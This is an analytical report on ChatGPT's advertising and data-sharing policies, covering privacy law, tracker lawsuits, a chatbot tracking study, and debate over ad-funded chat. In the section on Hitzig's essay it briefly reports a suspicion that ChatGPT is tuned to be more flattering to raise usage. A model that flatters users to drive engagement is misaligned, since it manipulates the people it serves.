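The California Consumer Privacy Act defines selling more broadly. A business sells personal information if it discloses it to a third party for money "or other valuable consideration", such as a service or a discount. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claim that it had sold customers' data without telling them. The state argued that Sephora had let other companies track visitors to its website in exchange for analytics and advertising services.

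The same law defines sharing separately from selling. A business shares personal information if it discloses it to a third party for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which means aiming ads at people based on what they did on other companies' sites and apps. This counts as sharing whether or not the business gets anything in return. Maya's case fits the definition well, since she sees an ad on Instagram because she signed up with OpenAI. California voters added the definition in 2020, after some companies had argued that they weren't selling data if an advertising platform didn't pay for it.

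| Meaning | What counts | OpenAI's disclosures to marketing partners |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell" in everyday speech | Data for money | No |
| "Sell" in California | Data for money or another benefit | OpenAI says no, but a lawyer could dispute it |
| "Share" in California | Data for cross-context behavioral advertising, paid or unpaid | Yes, in OpenAI's own description |

OpenAI's wording follows these distinctions closely. It writes, "We don't 'sell' Personal Data", but says it may "share limited data with select marketing partners", which some state laws call targeted advertising or sharing for cross-context behavioral advertising. A compliance assessment by ConductAtlas concludes that the practice is probably sharing under California law. If so, OpenAI would have to offer an opt-out link and obey Global Privacy Control, and it says it does both.

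The quotation marks probably indicate a legal term. If so, OpenAI is denying more than an ordinary reader would assume, because California's definition also covers exchanges that don't involve money. It isn't clear which state's definition OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) lists 19 states whose laws require the company to make specific disclosures, and those states don't all define a sale the same way. Virginia, for example, counts only exchanges for money.

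Whether OpenAI sells data under California law depends on its contracts with its marketing partners. The law makes an exception for service providers, which may handle data only on a business's behalf, but OpenAI says these partners "are not service providers". If Meta may use the identifiers to improve its own advertising system, and OpenAI gets better-aimed ads in return, a lawyer could call that exchange a sale. OpenAI could answer that it pays for the ads with money and provides the data only so that the ads reach the right people. The distinction makes little difference to Californians who opt out, because the law lets them refuse both sales and sharing.

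### Whether the April change broke the January promise

In January, OpenAI promised never to sell users' data to advertisers. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the April change "a departure from" that promise, but acknowledged that the new policy doesn't authorize sales. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI makes data-sharing official and prepares for EU ad expansion* (2026) also described a shift. PPC Land examined the policy clause by clause and concluded that OpenAI's January commitments "remain intact in letter".

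PPC Land's reading is better. OpenAI isn't taking money for the data, and Meta receives it as a company that sells advertising space, not as an advertiser in ChatGPT. OpenAI told Adweek, the trade magazine that first reported the change, that its policy of not sharing conversations with advertisers was the same as before. It said it may share "limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs or device IDs" for users who don't opt out.

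Part of the confusion comes from the April update, which covered two flows of data. OpenAI receives purchase records from companies that advertise in ChatGPT and sends identifiers to companies that carry OpenAI's own ads. The decoration shop doesn't receive anyone's cookie ID under either clause. EMARKETER merged the two flows when it wrote that OpenAI had begun "sharing user data with marketers", which sounds as though the shop does receive those IDs.

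OpenAI did drop a commitment in April, though not the one these articles cited. In the previous US policy, OpenAI denied engaging in targeted advertising or cross-context behavioral advertising, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). Software wrote that comparison and no person checked it, but it agrees with PPC Land's finding that the clause on sharing with marketing partners was new. An undated ConductAtlas entry, *No Sale or Sharing for Behavioral Advertising*, attributes the same denial to OpenAI's policy for the rest of the world. In January, OpenAI's promise and US privacy policy together stated that it neither sold data nor shared it for targeted ads. By May, only the commitment not to sell data remained.

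OpenAI has since loosened the clause about incoming data too. In its May policy, OpenAI wrote that it "may receive" information from advertisers to measure and improve ads. In the 10 September version, OpenAI wrote that it "receive[s]" this information and uses it for "purposes described in this Policy", which include promoting its own products. Read literally, this would allow OpenAI to use an order from the decoration shop to decide whether to advertise ChatGPT to the buyer on Instagram. OpenAI hasn't said that it does so.

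### The lawsuit over Meta and Google trackers

Many websites contain trackers, code that makes a visitor's browser send data to another company. OpenAI's pixel does this on shops' websites. Meta and Google offer similar trackers, the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics. These trackers often send the page's address and title, along with cookies that can connect the visit to the person's Facebook or Google account. On a chatbot's website, the address or title might contain words from the conversation.

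Saje Lim, a Californian, sued OpenAI in the Northern District of California on 5 May 2026, alleging that these two trackers had passed on ChatGPT users' queries. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described the case as one of the first of its kind in federal court. According to p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, Lim dropped the case on 13 May but kept the right to sue again. Top Class Actions' *OpenAI class action claims ChatGPT queries shared with Meta, Google* (2026) names Bursor & Fisher as Lim's lawyers.

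The same firm filed a similar case that day in the Southern District of California for Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident. The complaint in *Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, number 3:26-cv-03000, has 36 pages and four counts, according to PPC Land (2026). Couture wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered queries on ChatGPT's website.

Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health, her finances and other private matters in 2025 and 2026, in the same browser she used for her Facebook and Google accounts. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* quotes her central allegation, that when users enter queries, OpenAI "discloses that information to Meta in real time". She alleges the same about Google. In a second article on the case, PPC Land lists the data allegedly disclosed as conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers.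 Couture accuses OpenAI of breaking federal and California wiretap laws, and of "intrusion upon seclusion", a California claim for highly offensive invasions of privacy.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in July. It argued that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy when she created her account, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Before Judge Marilyn Huff ruled, Couture rewrote the complaint to quote OpenAI's publicity. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day in one report, and had said in another that 200 million people a month ask it financial questions. Couture argues that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT what they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

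OpenAI filed a second motion to dismiss on 19 August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose information about their use of ChatGPT, "including their prompts", to third parties. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) adds that OpenAI believes the policy makes no exception for questions about health or budgeting. Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, and it is unclear whether she has ruled since.

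OpenAI's defence that Couture consented to disclosures can be consistent with its promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. OpenAI needs outside companies to run ChatGPT, for example to host its data, and its policy lets it disclose prompts to them for that work. OpenAI can also argue that Couture consented without admitting that Meta or Google received her prompts.

But the defence is weaker if Meta and Google were free to use the data for their own advertising. The clause about vendors might cover work they did for OpenAI on its instructions, but it is harder to see how it would cover that use. Couture's visits began in 2025, and if ConductAtlas is right about the old policy, OpenAI was then telling Americans that it didn't share data for targeted advertising. The proposed class could also include people who used ChatGPT without an account and so never accepted a policy when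 signing up.

Couture has to prove that the trackers received prompts, or something meaningful derived from them, and not just routine technical data. p4sc4l identified the same problem in Lim's case. Wiretap laws mainly protect the contents of a communication. A question like "Is this lump cancer?" is clearly content, but the fact that a browser opened chatgpt.com at 9.14 probably isn't.

Two other users have sued over disclosure to human reviewers rather than to trackers. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. 404 Media's test ad also concerned human reviewers.

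### What a test of 20 chatbots found

*Tracking Conversations*, the study that used the prompt "pregnancy test near me", offers some independent evidence of what trackers receive. Muhammad Jazlan, Ethan Wang and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots. They created a new account on each, typed the prompt once, and recorded what the browser sent until the answer was complete. They used Chrome because it didn't block trackers.

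The researchers then searched the recordings for the prompt, its keywords, a possible chat title, the chat's address and identifier, and the account holder's name and email address. Trackers often encode or hash these details, so the team also searched for dozens of such versions. Finally, they separated recipients that belonged to the chatbot's own company from outside recipients.

| What happened | Chatbots, out of 20 |
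|---|---|
| Information went to at least one outside company | 17 |
| The chat's address or identifier went to an outside company | 15 |
| Readable text from the conversation went to Microsoft Clarity | 3 |

Microsoft Clarity lets website owners replay what visitors saw and did. On Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, it received the user's exact prompt and parts of the answer. Several other chatbots, including Claude and Kimi, put the prompt or a word from it in the page title, where trackers could collect it.

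ChatGPT did better than that. The researchers found no prompt, keyword or full chat address going from it to an outside company. The only item of content they found was a chat identifier in the web address of a request to an outside company. The identifier contains no words from the conversation, but a company that receives it several times can tell the visits belong to the same chat. If the user has made the chat public through a link, the identifier might also help someone find it.

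The test account's name and email address also appeared in headers and cookies in ChatGPT's traffic. They may have gone only to OpenAI, which already had them. The researchers' examples of how names and email addresses reached outside companies come from other chatbots.

The team repeated the test with the private modes that seven of the chatbots offer, including ChatGPT's Temporary Chat. ChatGPT still contacted at least one outside company, but none of the private chats exposed the conversation's content or the user's identity to an outsider. Temporary Chat therefore seems to reduce tracking, in addition to keeping a conversation out of memory.

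These results neither support nor refute Couture's allegation that prompts go to Meta and Google. The study covers one ordinary ChatGPT session, apparently from late April 2026, while her visits go back to 2025. OpenAI could have changed its trackers in between, or they could behave differently for different users. If a tracker collected prompts in one session out of ten, a single test would miss it 90% of the time.

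The study is also limited as evidence about marketing cookies, because the researchers seem to have done it just before OpenAI announced the new policy. Repeating the test now, with Marketing Privacy on for some accounts and off for others, would show whether the setting changes what data the browser sends.

A browser test can't detect data that one company's server sends directly to another's. OpenAI could send Maya's hashed email address to Meta that way, just as a shop can report a purchase through the Conversions API. On ChatGPT, Jazlan and colleagues found some requests that contained fields related to Datadog and Statsig, two analytics services. These requests went to an address on chatgpt.com, so the researchers counted them as OpenAI's own traffic. A browser recording can't show whether OpenAI then passed the data on.

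### The Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents

A government agency can demand the internal records that researchers can't see. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

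The Commission's request about privacy policies may have nothing to do with ads or marketing cookies, since OpenAI's policy also covers how it trains models on conversations, how long it keeps them and when it gives them to the authorities. If the Commission did look at advertising, it could look beyond the legal definition of "sell". A literally true statement can still be deceptive if it gives reasonable customers a false impression, so the Commission could ask what ordinary users understood when OpenAI told them it would never sell their data.

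## Zoë Hitzig's resignation and the objection to ad-funded chat

Some critics would object to ads in ChatGPT even if OpenAI kept every promise as users understood it. The best known is Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ad test began. In her two years at the company, she had helped shape how it built and priced its models and had guided early safety policies. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay on 11 February. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) covered the essay the same day, and DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* contains the full text.

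### The essay

Hitzig doesn't think ads are immoral and accepts that they can help pay for expensive technology, but she worries about the material OpenAI can use to choose them. She writes that ChatGPT's users have created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". They told it about their medical fears, their relationship problems and their beliefs about God and the afterlife, in part because they thought it "had no ulterior agenda". Someone who asks a pharmacist about a rash knows that the pharmacist sells creams, and can decide how much to say. ChatGPT's users had less reason to hold back before it had ads. Hitzig fears that ads based on what they confided could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

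Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She was less confident about later versions, because she thought the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, Facebook promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but it later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement, meaning how much people use a service.

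Hitzig also suggests that OpenAI's principles may already be eroding. She cites reports that the company optimizes for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, "likely" by making the model more flattering. This is the weakest part of her case. OpenAI promised not to optimize for time spent, and someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute a day still counts as a daily user. The role of flattery is her inference. She wrote two days after the first ads appeared, so ad revenue can't have caused what the reports described, though the expectation of it might have.

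The essay objects to how OpenAI uses chats today and predicts that the company's rules will weaken. News coverage tended to merge these two arguments, though either could be right even if the other were wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* started with Hitzig's distrust of OpenAI's promises and then moved to the private things people had told ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* put more weight on the information behind the ads.

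### Privacy from advertisers is not privacy from OpenAI

The argument about how OpenAI uses chats today goes roughly like this:

1. People tell ChatGPT private things in order to get help, and many did so before it had ads.
2. OpenAI's software analyses these conversations to choose ads, and OpenAI charges advertisers for them.
3. Using what someone has confided to sell them things is wrong unless they have clearly agreed to it, even if nobody else finds out.
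4. So OpenAI's ads can wrong users even if no advertiser ever sees a chat.

OpenAI's own documents support the second premise. The company also acknowledged how private chats are when The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit, calling this data "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". OpenAI was arguing against giving chats to an outsider, which is consistent with using them itself. But if chats are that sensitive, users might reasonably want limits on what OpenAI does with them too.

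Sarah Kay Wiley had objected on the same grounds before Hitzig, on the day OpenAI announced its plans. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI’s Announcement of ChatGPT’s Advertising Pivot* (2026), she criticised the company for making money from "users' most intimate chat data".

The first premise is weaker for recent chats. People who have seen an ad below an answer can guess that the topic influenced it and decide what to type next. They couldn't do that before February, so the objection that a default setting isn't consent matters most for old chats.

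The third premise is the most disputable. OpenAI's software has to process every message to answer it, so one could argue that also using the message to choose an ad does no further harm. This is fairly convincing for the potluck, where an enchilada kit is close to what the user asked for. It is less convincing if someone has confessed a fear of dying alone and the software uses that fear to decide when to show a dating coach's ad. Nobody outside OpenAI learns anything in either case, but the second user has a much better reason to feel betrayed. The argument therefore supports keeping some confidences out of ad selection better than it supports banning ads from chats altogether.

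### The contractors who read chats

OpenAI's contractors also read some conversations, for reasons that have little to do with ads. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

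Cox didn't report that these contractors choose ads or pass anything to advertisers. Their work could continue without ads. Anthropic has no ads in its chatbot Claude, and it confirmed that it uses human review too. 404 Media later advertised the story inside ChatGPT, and Cox mentioned human review and ad targeting together as two things that can happen to prompts users may assume are private.

Project Lily supports one part of the argument about internal use, because it shows that a conversation can be kept from advertisers and still be read by other people. It isn't evidence about whether OpenAI should use conversations to sell ads. A user could accept human review because it improves the answers but still object to the ads, or accept ads chosen by software but be horrified that a stranger might read the chat.

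### Senator Markey's letter

On 22 January, before the test began, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Markey credited OpenAI with "important safeguards", such as placing ads below answers. But he wrote that when people share personal thoughts, health questions or family problems, OpenAI "must not repurpose those exchanges to inform advertising". His demand goes further than OpenAI's rule against ads near sensitive topics, because it would also stop OpenAI from using what people say about those topics in one chat to choose ads in a later one.

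Markey asked whether someone who talks to ChatGPT during a crisis could later see ads influenced by that conversation. He called such a spillover "not only possible but predictable". He asked nine questions in all and requested written answers by 12 February.

OpenAI's public statements have since answered some of these questions. Three days before the deadline, it announced that it would use past chats to choose ads. It also now uses data from outside ChatGPT, because advertisers can supply purchase records and customer lists. The question about sensitive chats is still open. Neither OpenAI nor Markey's office appears to have published a formal reply.

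Markey sent similar letters to six other companies. Senator Markey's office (2026) mentioned the letters when it announced his Youth AI Privacy Act on 25 March, but didn't mention any replies. The bill would ban chatbots from showing ads to minors, and would stop companies from using what minors type for anything except answering them or dealing with safety problems. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private individuals could enforce it. OpenAI already tries not to show ads to minors, but the bill would make that a legal duty. It wouldn't give adults the protection that Markey demanded in January.

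### Whether revenue will weaken the rules

The prediction that OpenAI will weaken its rules depends on different premises:

1. OpenAI could earn more from ads by using more of what people type, giving advertisers more information or making ads more prominent.
2. OpenAI is under pressure to earn more.
3. OpenAI can change most of its rules without anyone's permission.
4. So OpenAI will probably weaken them over time.

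There is good evidence of financial pressure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. It also notes that in 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". That remark was not a promise, but OpenAI did change course.

In April, a day after OpenAI released its first ads sold by the click, John Battelle argued that the pressure might affect ChatGPT itself. Marketers could now compare the ads' results with those from Google and Meta, he said, and if OpenAI's ads did worse, the company would have "no choice but to modify its products to drive better performance". He also cited OpenAI's ambition to build a $100 billion advertising business in less than four years.

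When advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. At $4 a click, it earns $52 from a thousand views if 1.3% of those views lead to a click, and $80 if 2% do. More relevant ads might raise the click rate and be better for users. But OpenAI might also raise it by using more of people's past chats, or by making ads look more like part of the answer.

According to OpenAI, by the end of August advertisers in most campaigns were paying by the click or asking its system to optimize for an outcome such as a sale. This confirms that the incentive Battelle described exists, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has acted on it.

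"No choice" is too strong, because OpenAI could accept a less profitable ad business, especially if it has other income. European law and the Federal Trade Commission also limit how freely it can change its rules. The comparison with Facebook is also limited, because Hitzig chose one company whose promises failed, which doesn't show how often that happens. Cox's documents offer some evidence against Hitzig's suspicion about flattery, since they show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

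### OpenAI's case for ads

OpenAI's main argument is that ads let more people use ChatGPT. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Davos in January that its mission is to benefit all of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Even the $8-a-month plan costs $96 a year, a lot of money for many of ChatGPT's users. Without ads, OpenAI might have to give them fewer messages or a worse model. For someone who can't afford a tutor or a lawyer, that could be worse than seeing an ad below each answer.

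Hitzig points out that the most expensive chatbot subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month, and she doesn't want the best AI to be available only to people who can pay. But the people who benefit most from free access may also see the most ads. In the August audit, simulated accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads.

OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, services for companies and charges to developers, and it calls advertising "one pillar" of its business. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion. Facebook depended on ads for nearly all its income, so refusing a profitable but intrusive kind of ad would have cost it more than it would cost OpenAI.

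This gives OpenAI a financial reason to protect users. If ads brought in $1 billion a year and everything else brought in $20 billion, a scandal that cut the other income by 5% would cancel out the ad revenue. Companies that use ChatGPT for confidential work might be especially quick to leave. OpenAI can argue that its promise to put trust ahead of revenue is also good business.

OpenAI's figures suggest that ads haven't driven people away. After its encouraging report in March, the company wrote in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" throughout the global rollout. By October, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI hasn't published the trust measures, but if most users hated the ads, there would probably be some sign of it by now.

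### What $1 billion means

OpenAI announced on 31 August that ads had reached $1 billion in "annualized revenue run rate" less than 200 days after launch. That figure is what ads would bring in over a year at their recent pace, not what OpenAI had already earned from them.

OpenAI sees the figure as evidence that its approach works. Ads grew quickly while the company kept them labelled, separate from answers and barred from many subjects. They still brought in the equivalent of only about 5% of its 2025 revenue, so OpenAI didn't depend on them.

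Critics can cite the same figure, because a business that grows this fast acquires staff, advertisers and investors who expect it to keep growing. To get from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years, ad revenue would have to more than triple every year. OpenAI's computing in 2025 cost an estimated $9 billion or more, and ads at the August rate would pay for only about a ninth of that. OpenAI might be tempted to loosen the rules later, when adding countries and advertisers no longer brings enough growth.

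The two sides disagree about what OpenAI will do as ad revenue becomes more important to it, and an early sales figure can't settle that. The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from ads each year would be more informative, as would any changes to its ad rules after a disappointing year.

### Other ways to pay for free access

Hitzig says OpenAI does not have to choose between showing ads based on people's private fears and restricting AI to those who can pay, and she proposes three alternatives.

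One is for businesses to subsidize free users. A property company that uses AI to write listings it used to pay people to write could pay a surcharge that supports free access. Similarly, all American telephone carriers have to contribute to a fund for affordable service in rural areas and for people on low incomes. But if OpenAI alone added a surcharge, its business customers could go to a competitor, so the idea might need a law or an industry-wide agreement.

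Hitzig's second alternative keeps the ads but gives an independent board binding power over them. The board, which would include experts and representatives of users, would decide which conversation data OpenAI could use for ads, which policy changes were significant and what users had to be told. Hitzig cites German companies where workers hold up to half the seats on supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content Meta has to follow. This proposal most directly addresses the fear that OpenAI will rewrite its own rules. It could also address the objection to internal use, if the board barred OpenAI from using sensitive chats for ads.

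The third is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their encrypted health data there and can accept or refuse each request to use it for research. Nobody would want to decide on every ad separately, so ChatGPT users would have to set general rules, such as "never use anything about my family". OpenAI would still need to process the chats to answer them.

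Anthropic announced on 4 February that Claude would have no ads, alongside a Super Bowl commercial mocking ads in chatbots, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. An assistant with ads, it says, has a reason to look for something to sell as well as to explore the possible causes. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximize use, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It also thinks advertising incentives "tend to expand over time".

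Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so the pledge is also marketing. Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and subscribers. It acknowledges that its choice has tradeoffs and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. Hitzig adds that Claude has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, so the example doesn't prove that OpenAI could fund free access for a billion people the same way. The pledge isn't permanent, and Anthropic promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision.

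### How to tell whether the rules are eroding

Hitzig didn't say when she expected the rules to weaken, or by how much. Without a definition of weakening, critics and OpenAI could disagree about whether any change, including a new kind of ad, is erosion or ordinary growth. A reasonable test is whether OpenAI removes or narrows a protection users already had.

OpenAI's decision in April to drop its denial of targeted advertising from its US privacy policy meets that test. The looser rules on regulated advertisers arguably do too, while the spread of list targeting is harder to classify because OpenAI had never ruled it out. Showing ads in more countries doesn't meet the test, and neither does showing them during image generation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that those ads come with guardrails that judge whether a conversation is emotionally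 vulnerable. However, OpenAI has kept political ads out, added personal health to its excluded subjects and refused to report prompts to advertisers.

The record so far is therefore mixed. Some future changes would be more informative.

| Commitment | Would support the prediction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ads don't influence answers | ChatGPT recommends brands more often after they start advertising | Repeated outside tests find no such change |
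| No optimizing for time spent | OpenAI sets targets for longer or more frequent chats | OpenAI keeps a change that shortens chats and reduces ad views |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers | Advertisers get reports on individual prompts | OpenAI keeps refusing while large advertisers demand them |
| Users control their data | OpenAI removes the switch for past chats | OpenAI asks Americans before using past chats |
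| A way to avoid ads | The free option without ads disappears | It survives even if many people choose it |

Ads in the Plus plan would be a difficult case. OpenAI announced in January that Plus would have none, but its only lasting promise is to offer some way of avoiding ads, including "a paid tier that's ad-free". It could keep that promise by leaving Pro ad-free while putting ads in Plus, though Plus subscribers would understandably see this as erosion. OpenAI's plan to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways" could also test its rules, if it means ads that are harder to distinguish from answers.

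If OpenAI keeps a rule even when doing so loses money, that is better evidence of its commitment than keeping a rule it has no reason to break. For example, refusing to report prompts to advertisers means more if an important advertiser leaves because of it. Similarly, weakening a rule after ad revenue drops is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than weakening it to fix an obvious mistake, such as blocking ads in harmless chats.

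Researchers could start collecting this evidence now by saving OpenAI's policies every month and repeating the August audit each year with similar accounts and prompts. They should also track the privacy rules of chatbots without ads. If Anthropic, for example, loosened its rules as much as OpenAI did over the same period, advertising would probably not be the main cause.
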